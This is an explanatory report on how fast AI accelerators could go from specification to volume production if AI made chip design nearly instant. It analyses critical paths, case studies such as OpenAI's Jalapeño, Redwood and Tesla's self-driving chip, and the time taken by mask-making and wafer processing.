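# The shortest time from chip specification to volume production if AI makes design nearly instant

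## What is being timed, and which steps are assumed to take no time?

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the matrix arithmetic behind neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Most companies that design accelerators own no factory. They send the finished design to a foundry, a firm such as TSMC that makes chips for others, and the foundry prints it onto silicon wafers layer by layer. It has usually taken around two years to get from a written specification to a steady output of usable chips, and about half of that time or more tends to pass before the foundry receives the design.

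AI systems now do part of the design work. If they came to do nearly all of it in hours or days, only the physical steps would still take significant time. How short those steps can get matters for forecasts of AI progress. Better algorithms and training can make AI much more capable on existing chips (a *software-driven jump*). The improved systems might then design much better accelerators within a week, but those accelerators would add no computing power until a factory had made them.

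### From specification to volume production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides a conventional project into thirteen steps. The first is planning, which ends with a *specification*, the written statement of what the chip must do. This report measures time from the point when the specification is finished.

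Architects then choose the chip's main blocks, the width of its memory connections and the area each block may occupy. Logic designers describe how those blocks behave in register transfer level (RTL) code, which sets out how data moves between small storage elements on each clock tick. Typically only 20 to 30% of this code is new, and the rest is for licensed or reused blocks, such as memory controllers.

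Verification checks that the RTL does what the specification requires. Engineers simulate the design on millions of random but legal inputs, and for selected parts they prove mathematically that no input can break a given rule. They track which lines, branches and scenarios the tests have exercised, and covering the last tenth can take weeks. Meanwhile, software teams write firmware and drivers using emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips that imitate the design at reduced speed.

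Once the team freezes the RTL code, physical layout begins. Software translates the code into logic gates, places the gates on the die and routes the wires between them. Final checks cover timing, power and the foundry's geometric rules, which can fill more than a thousand pages. *Tape-out* is the handover of the finished layout to the foundry.

The remaining work is mostly physical. The foundry corrects the shapes for optical distortion and has a *mask set* (the patterned plates used to print each layer) made. It then processes the wafers in thousands of steps over months. Packaging comes next, which for a large accelerator means mounting one or more logic dies beside stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) on a shared base.

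The first working samples to come back are called *first silicon*. During *bring-up*, engineers power them on, look for faults and run real software. Wong and colleagues note that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Firmware can work around some faults, but others require a *respin*, a corrected version that needs new masks and more wafer steps. *Qualification* then subjects chips and packages to heat, humidity and long operation to show that they will last. After that, the foundry raises output until it reaches *volume production*.

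*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates three steps that are loosely called "testing": bring-up, which shows whether the design works; reliability qualification; and production screening, which sorts good units from defective ones. Bring-up and qualification happen once per version, but screening continues for as long as the factory makes the chip.

### The conventional schedule

Published figures are mostly around two years, but they cover different steps. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Google's chief scientist, Dean (2019), gave 18 to 24 months to finish a design, fabricate it and install the parts in a data centre. In a talk abstract, he allotted one to two years to design and implementation alone, before fabrication starts. In an interview that Meta (2023) published, its chip-design lead, Olivia Wu, put the development cycle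 at one and a half to two years, and sometimes four. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives about 18 months from RTL to bring-up, which excludes architecture work before RTL and qualification after bring-up.

The time between chip releases is a poor guide to how long one chip takes to develop, because the development of successive chips overlaps. Meta (2026) wrote that the industry usually launches a new AI chip every one to two years, and that Meta could now do so every six months or less. Meta also observed in *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) that hardware often reaches production two years after engineers projected the workloads for it. A firm that needed two years per chip and launched one every six months would have about four in development at once.

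Verification takes the largest share, roughly half of project time across the 604 respondents in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). That share has hardly changed since the 2018 round, for which *Part 8* of Siemens' write-up reports an average of 53%. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of project effort, depending on the design. Time and effort are different quantities, and none of these figures is a share of the calendar time from specification to volume production, so they can't simply be subtracted from two years.

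Wang divides the elapsed time from specification to a qualified die into 15% for specification and RTL, 35% for verification, 20% for layout and its checks, 20% for fabrication and assembly, and 10% for testing and qualifying the silicon. These figures are assumptions for a worked example, not industry medians. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a schedule becomes *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole schedule becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. This speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *s* is. Specification, design and verification take 70% of the time in Wang's example, so speeding them up can make the whole project at most about 3.3 times faster, and a two-year project would still take a little over seven months.

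The same limit applies inside the design phase. *Design Conductor* (2026), which describes an AI agent that built a small processor, argues that such agents must cover every step up to the layout file, or the steps left to people will determine how long design takes.

### The thought experiment

This report assumes that all the steps between specification and tape-out (architecture, logic design, verification, layout and final checks) take hours or days. It also assumes that the specification is complete on day zero and accurately expresses what its writers meant, which might not hold. In Wang's example, a phrase like "preserve throughput" can mean a steady rate, an average under bursts or a guaranteed delay, and an AI could build and test the wrong one without running into a contradiction.

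This report assumes that the manufacturing process already exists, along with its design rules, its design kit (the models and standard parts that foundries give to designers), and licensed blocks for it. It also assumes that the factory is already equipped and running. Developing a process takes much longer than designing a chip for it, and a design that depended on a new process would have to wait for that development. For Intel's 18A process, Wong and colleagues report that customers had an early design kit in September 2022, that the production-ready kit came in July 2024, and that Intel launched its first 18A processors in January 2026.

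At small scale, present practice is not very far from the premise of near-instant design. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that an agent took 80 hours to design and verify an accelerator for running language models and to map it to an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure. No foundry made the accelerator, and designing it was a far smaller task than designing a leading product such as AMD's MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors on twelve logic dies. OpenAI's Jalapeño, a full-size chip, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, according to the company's account in Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*.

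Part of the remaining gap is computing time. Emulators run at around 50 MHz, so they take forty seconds to reproduce one second of a 2 GHz chip's operation, and ordinary simulation is about a thousand times slower than emulation. Verifying a large accelerator in days would require running many such tests in parallel. The floor does not depend on whether anyone achieves this, and if design took a month, the total would rise by at most a month.

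### Four finish lines

The time a chip takes can be measured to at least four milestones, which news reports often confuse. The first is first silicon, when samples work in a laboratory. The second is qualification, when a version of the chip has passed its stress tests. The third is first volume shipments, when users start to receive chips in steady quantity. The fourth is a noticeable share of the installed base, when the new chips supply, say, several percent of all the AI computing power in operation.

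Tesla's first self-driving chip shows how far apart these can be. *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, on the engineering blog Perspectives, gives the dates from an April 2019 company presentation.

| Date | Event | Months since start | Months since design finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Tesla hires the project's leader | 0 | – |
| August 2017 | Design finished | 18 | 0 |
| December 2017 | First chip back from the foundry | 22 | 4 |
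| April 2018 | Revision completed | 26 | 8 |
| July 2018 | Final production part qualified | 29 | 11 |
| December 2018 | Full software working | 34 | 16 |
| March 2019 | First car models ship with the chip | 37 | 19 |

Design took 82% of the time to Tesla's first silicon, 62% of the time to a qualified part and just under half of the time to cars on sale. If design had taken no time, Tesla would have had its first chip in less than a fifth of the time, but cars on sale in just over half the time. The speedup from near-instant AI design therefore depends on which milestone is used as the endpoint.

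The programme is an imperfect guide to a data-centre accelerator because the chip had to pass automotive qualification, its software was not ready until five months after it qualified, and its package had no HBM. Electrek puts the time from tape-out to volume production for car-grade AI chips at 12 to 18 months.

Even for this one chip, reports of the dates differ. Tech Monitor reported that "full production" began in July 2018, the same month the Perspectives timeline gives for the part's qualification. Both can be true if the factory began volume production immediately after qualification. The first cars with the chip came eight months later.

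"Production" can also mean live use. The Register (2016) reported that Google moved its first TPU from first tested silicon to production within 22 days, meaning that the chip was doing work in Google's own data centres. A company that writes its own software and has no outside customers can use early chips almost as soon as they pass their tests. This shortens the time between first silicon and first useful work, but it does not bring volume manufacturing any closer. Some in-house chips also take longer to deploy. In March 2026, Meta had finished laboratory tests of its MTIA 400 but was still preparing to deploy it.

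How quickly a new chip spreads through the installed base depends on how output compares with the number of devices already in use. At the time of its presentation, Tesla had about 500,000 suitably equipped cars on the road and expected to have a million a year later. If every new car carried the new chip and no old cars were retrofitted, about half the fleet would have the chip after that year, however quickly Tesla had designed it.

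### Floors and critical paths

*Floor* here means the shortest time from specification to volume production that the physical stages allow under the assumptions above. Wang writes a chip's expected delivery time as the expected time for a clean first pass, plus the probability of each kind of rework multiplied by the delay it would add. A forecast needs both parts, but the floor leaves out rework and assumes each remaining stage runs at its fastest credible pace instead of its average one.

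Most projects will therefore take longer than the floor, many of them much longer. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with first silicon, and 75% ran behind schedule. Near-perfect verification should improve those odds, though first silicon can also miss its targets for speed, power or reliability. Long delays don't disprove the floor, but a single programme that finished sooner under the same assumptions would. So where estimates of a stage's length differ, the floor should use the shortest credible one.

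The total time is the length of the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Adding up all the stages would give too large a number, because some can run at the same time. Suppose, with invented durations, that a foundry needs 10 weeks to process the wafers, a supplier needs 14 weeks to deliver the memory, and packaging needs 3 weeks and cannot begin until both have arrived. The durations add up to 27 weeks, but if the wafers and the memory start together, the chips are ready after 17, and the critical path runs through memory and packaging. Cutting wafer processing from 10 weeks to 6 would save no time. Cutting memory delivery from 14 weeks to 8 would save only four weeks, because packaging would then have to wait for the wafers.

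If design takes 60 weeks and the company orders its memory on the first day, the memory arrives long before it is needed. The critical path runs through design, wafers and packaging, and the project takes 73 weeks. If design is instantaneous, the project takes 17 weeks, which is 4 more than wafers and packaging need, because memory delivery is now on the critical path.

In real projects, much of the other work happens during design. Companies tell their suppliers during planning how many wafers, memory stacks and packages they will want, and they write firmware while the layout is still in progress. If design is nearly instant, each of these tasks either has to start before the specification exists, for instance as a standing order for parts that any accelerator could use, or may fall on the critical path.

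## What do recent AI-assisted chip programmes show?

The best-documented case of AI shortening the design of a large accelerator is Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom and announced in June 2026. Jalapeño only runs trained models, but it is otherwise comparable to the leading data-centre chips. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos of SemiAnalysis, 2026), the chip's main die is about as large as lithography machines can print, TSMC makes it on the same process generation as Nvidia's Rubin, and the package uses HBM4 memory, as Rubin does.

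### How long Jalapeño took to design

OpenAI (2026) gives two different endpoints for its nine-month figure. In its opening summary, OpenAI says the chip went "from design to production" in nine months, but in the body it counts the nine months from initial design to manufacturing tape-out. Only the tape-out endpoint fits the other dates. Shan and colleagues place the tape-out in November 2025, and when OpenAI announced the chip seven months later, it had engineering samples running in a laboratory, but the chip was not in production.

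Accounts of the starting point differ too. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from the August conference where OpenAI presented the design, counts nine months from the first RTL code. It also describes an OpenAI timeline that places the architecture concept in late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. Lorica's *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (2026), an interview with Richard Ho, who leads hardware at OpenAI, includes second-hand figures of nine, 16 and 19 months.

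The nine-month and 16-month figures are compatible because they start from different events. Counting back from November 2025 puts the start of OpenAI's hiring around July 2024 (16 months), a concept by the end of that year, and the first RTL around February 2025 (nine months).

The time AI seems to have saved depends on where the measurement starts. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half. Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out, a third to a half less than the 18 to 24 months that Futurum Group regards as fast for a chip of this class. Comparing its nine months from first RTL with 18 to 24 months from concept would overstate the saving.

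Jalapeño also had no finished specification when design started. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI told the conference that the specification converged during the design work. Engineers simulated workloads, changed the RTL, measured the resulting speed, power and area, and repeated the process. They made major changes up to the day the team froze the RTL.

OpenAI's engineers partly learned what to specify by designing the chip, which complicates the assumption that a complete specification exists on day zero. Near-instant design would make each round of designing and revising the specification much faster, so a team could build and measure many candidates before choosing one. People would still need time to decide what the chip is for, and to hire a team if they have none.

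### What the AI did

According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's technical results, the company began using GPT-4o on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. The models redesigned small arithmetic circuits that the chip repeats many times. One new multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles.

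OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector units, which operate on lists of numbers, and by about 10% in its matrix units. It confirmed the changes on working silicon during bring-up. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported savings of 8% for the vector units and 10% for the matrix units.

Smaller circuits let a chip of a given size do more work, or do the same work with less silicon, but they don't by themselves bring tape-out forward. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI shortened the design, measurement and verification loops, and let the team fit more computing performance into the chip without missing its date.

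Ho described those loops in remarks that Futurum Group reported. His engineers start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, on reducing area, and on timing closure, which means adjusting a design until every signal arrives within its clock cycle. The agents read the logs from the design software, look for the cause of a failure, change the settings and run the software again. Ho said that hardware agents can't simply write, compile and test code. Engineers still direct the work, and Ho presents the agents as a way to make each engineer more effective.

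OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also measured about the circuit improvements. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* summarises a podcast from October 2025, a month before tape-out, in which he said that the models had found optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks to identify. People had already optimised the components before OpenAI applied large amounts of computation to them. By his account, the models did work that experts could have done, but sooner. Jalapeño took six to twelve months less than a fast conventional project, and saving weeks on individual circuits would add up to that only if many of those savings came one after another on the critical path.

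Other factors also made the project fast. OpenAI credits Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon and the close work between its own hardware and software teams. Futurum Group adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing packaging methods for custom accelerators, many of them for Google's TPUs, so Jalapeño could use an existing manufacturing platform. Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Jalapeño shows that a well-funded team with AI tools and an experienced partner can design a leading accelerator in about a year, but how much of the saving came from AI is unclear because none of these accounts breaks down the time saved by cause.

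### AMD's circuits and processors from a specification

In November 2026 OpenAI published results from a collaboration with AMD. As 凤凰网 reports them, OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. The GPU blocks improved by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. Blocks in AMD's next flagship CPU improved by single-digit percentages.

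OpenAI says the GPU work achieved about a year of normal design progress in under five months, a speedup of at least 2.4 times on one part of the design process. At 2.4 times the normal speed, a whole year of design would still take five months, far longer than the hours or days that the thought experiment assumes.

The results are significant because AMD, a commercial chip company, was willing to commit masks and wafers to circuits that an AI had rewritten. It put some of the changes into a chip design that it had recently sent for manufacturing, and added others to the production files for later versions.

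These are improvements to existing blocks. The same publication includes a broader test, designing a processor from a written specification, which OpenAI used to measure how well its models handle chip design from end to end. The processor core was based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may implement.

In an earlier task of the same kind, Design Conductor, the agent discussed above, designed a small processor. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that the agent worked on its own from a 219-word specification and produced a complete layout file in 12 hours.

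The resulting processor was about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011, and its designers had tested it only in simulation. They used an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process. No factory runs that exact process, so making the chip would require redoing the layout with a real foundry's kit. The 12 hours are still informative because they include physical layout, which many demonstrations of AI chip design leave out.

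### Redwood

The start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood in August 2026. Its function is closer to the premise, because it is an AI accelerator that runs real language models. The company intends it for robots, drones and other devices that must run AI on little power. It consists of a grid of matrix and vector engines, an on-chip network connecting them, and hardware that keeps the engines supplied with work.

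Two human architects wrote the specification, and Architect Labs' AI system used it to generate all of the RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware, drivers and compute kernels (the short programs that do the arithmetic) in under two weeks. The company reports that its tests covered more than 95% of the code and of the planned functions in every block, and that the first version it loaded onto an FPGA had no hardware bugs. A small configuration, Redwood Nano, runs models such as Qwen on that FPGA at 250 MHz.

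Architect Labs claims that Redwood delivers 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, at 1.9 times lower power, or about 3.4 times the performance per watt. It measured the Nvidia product but projected Redwood's numbers, using measurements on the FPGA to calculate how the design would perform on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) therefore calls the project a prototype and a projection.

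Running a design on an FPGA provides good evidence that the logic works, because it allows far more test cases than simulation does and uses real software. But it provides little evidence about faults that arise only in the finished silicon, such as a signal that arrives late on a long wire, a voltage that sags when thousands of units switch at once, or a memory interface that fails when the chip is hot. The AI system's listed outputs also include no physical layout for a foundry. Redwood's two weeks therefore end well before tape-out, the point at which Jalapeño's nine months end.

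Redwood Nano is also much smaller than Jalapeño. It fits on an FPGA, while Jalapeño fills about as much silicon as one exposure can print and has to work with HBM and thousands of other chips. Architect Labs says that Redwood can scale up or become part of a larger data-centre chip, but it has not demonstrated either. Redwood does show that an AI system can turn a specification for a small accelerator into a working, thoroughly tested design in two weeks.

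### What still takes time in design

Architect Labs says that after a change to Redwood's specification, the AI system can regenerate the hardware, verify it again and load it onto the FPGA in under 48 hours. It says the exception is work on the complete chip, which did not get shorter because it is limited by how long the design software takes to run.

Software run time can limit the schedule even when there are enough engineers. An AI agent can write RTL in minutes, but it must then wait for conventional layout, simulation and timing software to run. Engineers can split a chip into blocks and process them in parallel, but some checks need the whole chip. If one of those fails, the agent has to change the design and rerun the check.

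Suppose, with invented numbers, that one full pass through layout and final checks takes a day and that a design needs twenty passes before it is clean. Those passes take almost three weeks even if the AI needs no time between them. More computers would let the agent try many alternatives in each pass, which might reduce the number of passes, but they wouldn't make each pass much shorter if the software can't divide the job any further. Similarly, in Ho's overnight runs, hundreds of agents work at once, but each has to wait for its tools before it can try again.

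Nvidia, which has more experience with large accelerators than either OpenAI or Architect Labs, still treats near-instant design as a goal. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports a March 2026 conversation in which the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, imagined asking a model for a new GPU and having the design a couple of days later. He also described how far Nvidia was from being able to do this. Jalapeño's results, the AMD work and Redwood have appeared since then, so his assessment may already be out of date.

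Judging by these programmes, AI-assisted design takes several months to a year for a full-size accelerator and days or weeks for a small one. The main obstacles to designing large chips as quickly are tool running time and the need to settle the specification, and neither seems likely to keep design times at many months indefinitely. A few weeks of tool runs would also add little to a schedule whose later stages take most of a year or longer, as Jalapeño's do.

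### Jalapeño after tape-out

The table combines dates from OpenAI with dates that Shan and colleagues reported after visiting its laboratory. The month counts are approximate because the sources give only the month of the tape-out.

| Date | Event | Months after tape-out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| About July 2024 | Hiring begins | −16 | Reported |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About −12 | Reported |
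| About February 2025 | First RTL | −9 | Inferred |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 | Reported |
| Between early 2026 and late May 2026 | First samples reach the laboratory | About 4 or 6 | Inferred, sources conflict |
| June 2026 | Samples run at target speed and power | 7 | Reported |
| August 2026 | Second version (B0) in the factory, qualification continuing | 9 | Reported |
| By the end of 2026 | First deployment | Up to 13 | Planned |
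| January 2027 | Data-centre partners still collecting reliability data | 14 | Planned |
| During 2027, mostly late in the year | Production increases | 14 to 25 | Planned |

The date when first silicon arrived is the least certain. Shan and colleagues wrote on 25 August 2026 that OpenAI had achieved its results with only three months of bring-up on actual silicon. That would mean samples arrived in late May, about six months after tape-out. But according to ServeTheHome's account of OpenAI's timeline, the company's coding model Codex was running in early 2026 and ChatGPT not long after. If "early" means no later than March, OpenAI had working chips within about four months of tape-out.

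The two accounts could both be true if the three months covered only work on complete systems, or if Codex first ran on a simulator. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, but neither explanation is confirmed. Four to six months is the reasonable range, and Tesla's four-month wait for its first self-driving chip in 2017 matches the lower end.

Once OpenAI had samples, software advanced quickly. OpenAI says its engineers used Codex to bring three open-weight models, which anyone can download, to high performance within two months, although Jalapeño's original production plan did not include them. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. In another eight days the team went from running a model across eight chips to running it across 32. Tesla, by contrast, finished its software five months after its chip had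 qualified. Jalapeño's software seems to have been ready, or nearly ready, before its hardware.

OpenAI had a second version of Jalapeño, called B0, in the factory by late August. Chip companies usually label the first version A0, and a change of letter usually means that they altered the transistor layers as well as the wiring, which requires a largely new set of masks. Shan and colleagues report that B0 delivers about 25% more performance per watt than A0 and gives engineers a better record of what happens inside the chip. They do not describe B0 as a repair for a fault, and A0 clearly worked well enough to run large models, but B0 still requires a second round of mask-making and manufacturing.

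B0 probably affects when large numbers of chips can arrive. If OpenAI taped it out in the summer of 2026 and it takes the same four to six months as A0, the first B0 samples should come back between about October 2026 and February 2027. That timing is consistent with production rising gradually during 2027. It doesn't establish which version OpenAI plans to deploy first, since OpenAI could put A0 chips into its own data centres while it waits for B0.

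In August, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI said qualification was still under way, and it planned to begin deploying the chip by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027. It is unclear whether any of them had entered service by early December 2026. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, the first deployment will come at most about 13 months after tape-out.

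Volume production is further away. According to Shan and colleagues, most of the planned output falls at the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out. OpenAI's next target is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. Each rack of 128 chips, together with the rack of ordinary processors that controls it, draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 625 of these pairs, or 80,000 accelerators. A handful of racks in December would meet the goal of starting deployment but contain only a tiny fraction of those accelerators.

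Judging by these dates, speeding up design further would have achieved little. If first deployment comes 13 months after tape-out, it comes 22 months after the first RTL, and design takes about 40% of that time. Instant design would have let OpenAI reach first deployment about 1.7 times as fast. Measured to the end of 2027, when most of the output is due, the speedup would have been less than 1.4 times.

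OpenAI cut design time by a third to a half, but this shortened the path to first deployment by only about a fifth to a third. A conventional project that took 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out, then the same 13 months to first deployment, would have needed 31 to 37 months in total, compared with about 25 for Jalapeño.

A chip programme could, however, take less time than Jalapeño's 13 months. OpenAI had never made a chip before, it chose to make a second version, and some of the delay may come from racks, data centres or the supply of parts. In *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, Peddie expects hardware supply and data-centre operations, rather than chip design, to constrain the programme from here on.

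### Rubin, Maia and MTIA

Nvidia's Rubin is a useful comparison for Jalapeño because TSMC makes Rubin's main die on the same process generation and both chips use the same generation of memory. Shan and colleagues date Rubin's tape-out to October 2025, one month before Jalapeño's. In July 2026 Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published performance results from engineering samples. By late August, Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers.

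Rubin therefore went from tape-out to first shipments in about ten months, while Jalapeño still existed only as samples nine months after tape-out. Nvidia taped out one month before OpenAI, and its lead will have grown to about four months if OpenAI deploys its first systems in December. Both chips went through the same kind of factory, so most of the difference must have other causes. Nvidia has launched many accelerators, and it can reserve wafers, memory and packaging on a scale that a first-time designer would find hard to match.

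Both intervals are uncertain. Shan and colleagues specify that the tape-out dates refer to the complete package, which TSMC assembles using a method it calls CoWoS. The logic dies may have gone to the factory earlier. If so, the time from the first die's tape-out to shipment would be longer than ten months for Rubin and longer than the table shows for Jalapeño.

Rubin's dates also suggest that Nvidia started volume production before it had finished testing. If its wafers and packages took four to six months, as Jalapeño's first samples appear to have done, chips that shipped in August must have entered the factory between February and April. The first samples from an October tape-out would have come back in those same months. Nvidia probably started its volume wafers at about the time it received those samples, or even before. The industry calls this *at-risk production*, because a serious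 fault in the samples could make the wafers worthless. Nvidia has not confirmed this overlap, but without it, two passes through the factory, plus testing and system assembly, would be hard to fit into ten months.

Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA accelerator programmes show that experience with custom chips doesn't guarantee quick large-scale deployment. Shan and colleagues judge that neither programme has made a successful start, although both companies started well before OpenAI. Meta gives a more favourable account of its own programme, describing four MTIA chips in two years. The two accounts may measure success differently, since a company can complete several designs and still deploy few chips. The MTIA 400, for example, was still awaiting deployment in March 2026.

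According to Futurum Group, Jalapeño competes with Google's TPUs, Meta's MTIA and other accelerators for the same TSMC packaging lines, and this competition could determine the pace of deployment more than design ever did. Faster design would intensify the competition if it led more companies to bring finished layouts to the same factories at the same time.

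## How long do masks and wafer processing take?

Mask-making and wafer processing together take roughly four to six months after tape-out for an ordinary product on a leading process. Wafers spend most of that time waiting, so a chip that gets priority at every step can be ready much sooner.

### Making a mask

A mask is a square plate about 15 centimetres across that carries the pattern of one layer at four times its final size. Most masks are glass, and light shines through them. The finest layers of current chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which glass absorbs, so an EUV mask is a patterned mirror.

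Mask-making begins with data preparation. Light distorts very small features, so software alters the shapes in the layout until the distorted image matches the intended one. Other software corrects for distortions from mask-making itself and converts the shapes into instructions for the writing machine.

The best public figures on mask-making times come from the eBeam Initiative, an industry group that surveys mask makers every year. For the 2017 round, Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* reports that data preparation averaged more than 21 hours for 10- and 7-nanometre designs. For 28-nanometre designs it prints an average of "9.1 days", which should probably be 9.1 hours, because it gives only six days for making the whole mask. The eBeam Initiative (2018) reported 19 hours for 11- to 15-nanometre designs.

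More computers can shorten much of data preparation, but errors in this step were the leading cause of mask returns in 2017, at 28%, according to Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017).

An electron beam then draws the pattern in a sensitive coating on the plate. Older machines expose one small shape after another, so intricate patterns take longer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* (2018) reports that the average write time on these machines rose from 6.8 hours in 2017 to nearly 8.3 hours a year later. Fujimura and Willis (2019) report an average of 8.64 hours in *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative*.

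Newer multi-beam writers scan the plate with a large array of beams at once. They averaged 12.14 hours per mask in the year to June 2020 (TMCnet, 2020; Willis, 2020). Mask makers use them for the most difficult masks, so the higher average doesn't mean that they are slower at the same job. In a 2023 survey of industry specialists, 95% agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers (Semiconductor Digest, 2023).

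Write times may not have fallen much below the 2020 average. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key*, one panellist explains that fourth-generation multi-beam writers can make much finer features with less sensitive coatings, but that these coatings take a long time to expose. Mask makers have used at least part of the improvement in their machines to draw finer patterns rather than write masks faster.

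After writing the pattern, the mask maker develops, etches, cleans and measures the plate, then inspects it for defects. It can repair some defects, but for others it has to make the mask again. Fujimura and Willis report that about 94% of all masks were good in 2019, but only 74% of EUV masks were. The EUV figure rose to 91% a year later.

A mask took an average of nearly 12 days from order to completion at 10 and 7 nanometres in 2017. Semiconductor Engineering gives 11 days for 2019. Data preparation and writing take about 33 hours, or roughly an eighth of the total. Chemical processing, inspection, repair and waiting take the other nine or ten days, but it is unclear how that time is divided among them.

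EUV masks probably take longer than these averages. Semiconductor Digest (2022) reports that 70% of specialists surveyed that year expected EUV masks in 2024 to take longer than the most advanced conventional masks took in 2022.

### Why only the first masks delay the chip

Mask sets for 7- to 10-nanometre designs averaged 76 masks in the 2017 survey, compared with 25 for designs at 130 nanometres and above. If each mask takes half a day to write, a set of 80 for a leading chip needs about 40 days of machine time. That would be a serious delay if one machine wrote every mask and the foundry waited for the complete set.

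The foundry can start the wafers as soon as it has the masks for the first few layers, because a wafer needs only one mask at a time. The mask maker can deliver the rest while the wafers move through the factory. At 1.2 days per layer, a wafer needs its fiftieth mask about two months after it starts.

Suppose the first mask is ready *m* days after tape-out, later masks arrive at a rate of *r* per day, and the factory takes *d* days per layer. If 1/*r* is at most *d*, each mask arrives by the time it is needed, and mask-making adds only *m* days to the schedule. If 1/*r* is greater than *d*, waiting for masks adds a further (*n* − 1)(1/*r* − *d*) days for a chip with *n* layers.

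If one new mask arrives each day, an 80-layer chip that takes 1.2 days per layer never waits for a mask after the first. But if the factory speeds up to half a day per layer, waiting for masks adds 40 days and cancels most of the time saved, unless masks also arrive faster.

Mask making can keep pace with wafer processing for a single important chip. A multi-beam writer that takes 12.14 hours per mask, with 91% of masks good, produces about 1.8 usable masks a day. Two such writers could keep up with wafers moving at 0.3 days per layer, close to the fastest pace in industry targets. Many of the coarser layers don't need a multi-beam writer. The ten mask makers in Willis's survey delivered 558,834 masks in a year, so another set of 80 would add little to their total work, although the machines for the finest masks are scarcer.

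If each mask has a 94% chance of being good, there is a less than 1% chance that all 80 are good the first time, and about five will need to be remade. A failed later mask causes no delay if its replacement arrives before the wafer reaches that layer. But there is about a 46% chance that at least one of the first ten masks fails, which can delay the chip by several days. These early masks are also among the hardest to make, because the first layers form the transistors.

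Wafers can also pause if a mask is late. An EmbeddedRelated article on how long chips take to make describes "wafer banks", in which companies store partly finished wafers until they know which product they want. One company, Pericom, could finish such wafers in as little as five weeks. But wafers have to pause at safe points. IRDS's *Factory Integration* (2023), part of an industry roadmap, lists the time between certain operations as something factories must control to keep quality acceptable.

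Wafers started early may become scrap if someone finds a design error in a layer the factory has already printed. For a company in a hurry, saving several weeks is worth the risk of losing a few lots of wafers. An accelerator with several different logic dies needs a mask set for each design, but mask makers and the foundry can work on the designs in parallel. Machines that write directly on wafers need no masks, but they are far too slow for volume production.

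### Days per mask layer

*Fab cycle time* is the number of days a wafer spends in the factory from its first step to its last, including waiting. Engineers usually estimate it by multiplying the number of mask layers by the average days per layer. This works because the factory repeats similar steps for each layer. It adds or alters material, coats the wafer with resist, prints the pattern, etches it, and cleans and inspects the result. An 80-layer chip takes 96 days at 1.2 days per layer and 40 days at 0.5.

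The number of layers has grown with each generation. EmbeddedRelated cites 2017 estimates of about 60 layers at 14 and 10 nanometres, 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres and perhaps 100 at 5 nanometres without EUV. One EUV exposure can replace several conventional ones, so chips at 5 nanometres and below have needed fewer layers than that trend implied. For 3- and 2-nanometre chips, 80 to 100 layers is a reasonable working range.

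Estimates of days per layer vary more. In 2010 the research firm IC Knowledge put actual performance at 2.5 days. In 2017 Robert Leachman, who studied chip factories at the University of California, Berkeley, put the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best factories at 0.8. In 2019 Alvin Loke, then an engineer at Qualcomm, gave 1.5 to 2 days.

The industry's targets are at the faster end. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2015), from the roadmap that preceded the IRDS, set a 2026 target of 1.26 days per layer for ordinary lots. A lot is a group of wafers, usually 25, that travels through the factory in one carrier. At that rate, 80 layers take 101 days and 100 layers take 126.

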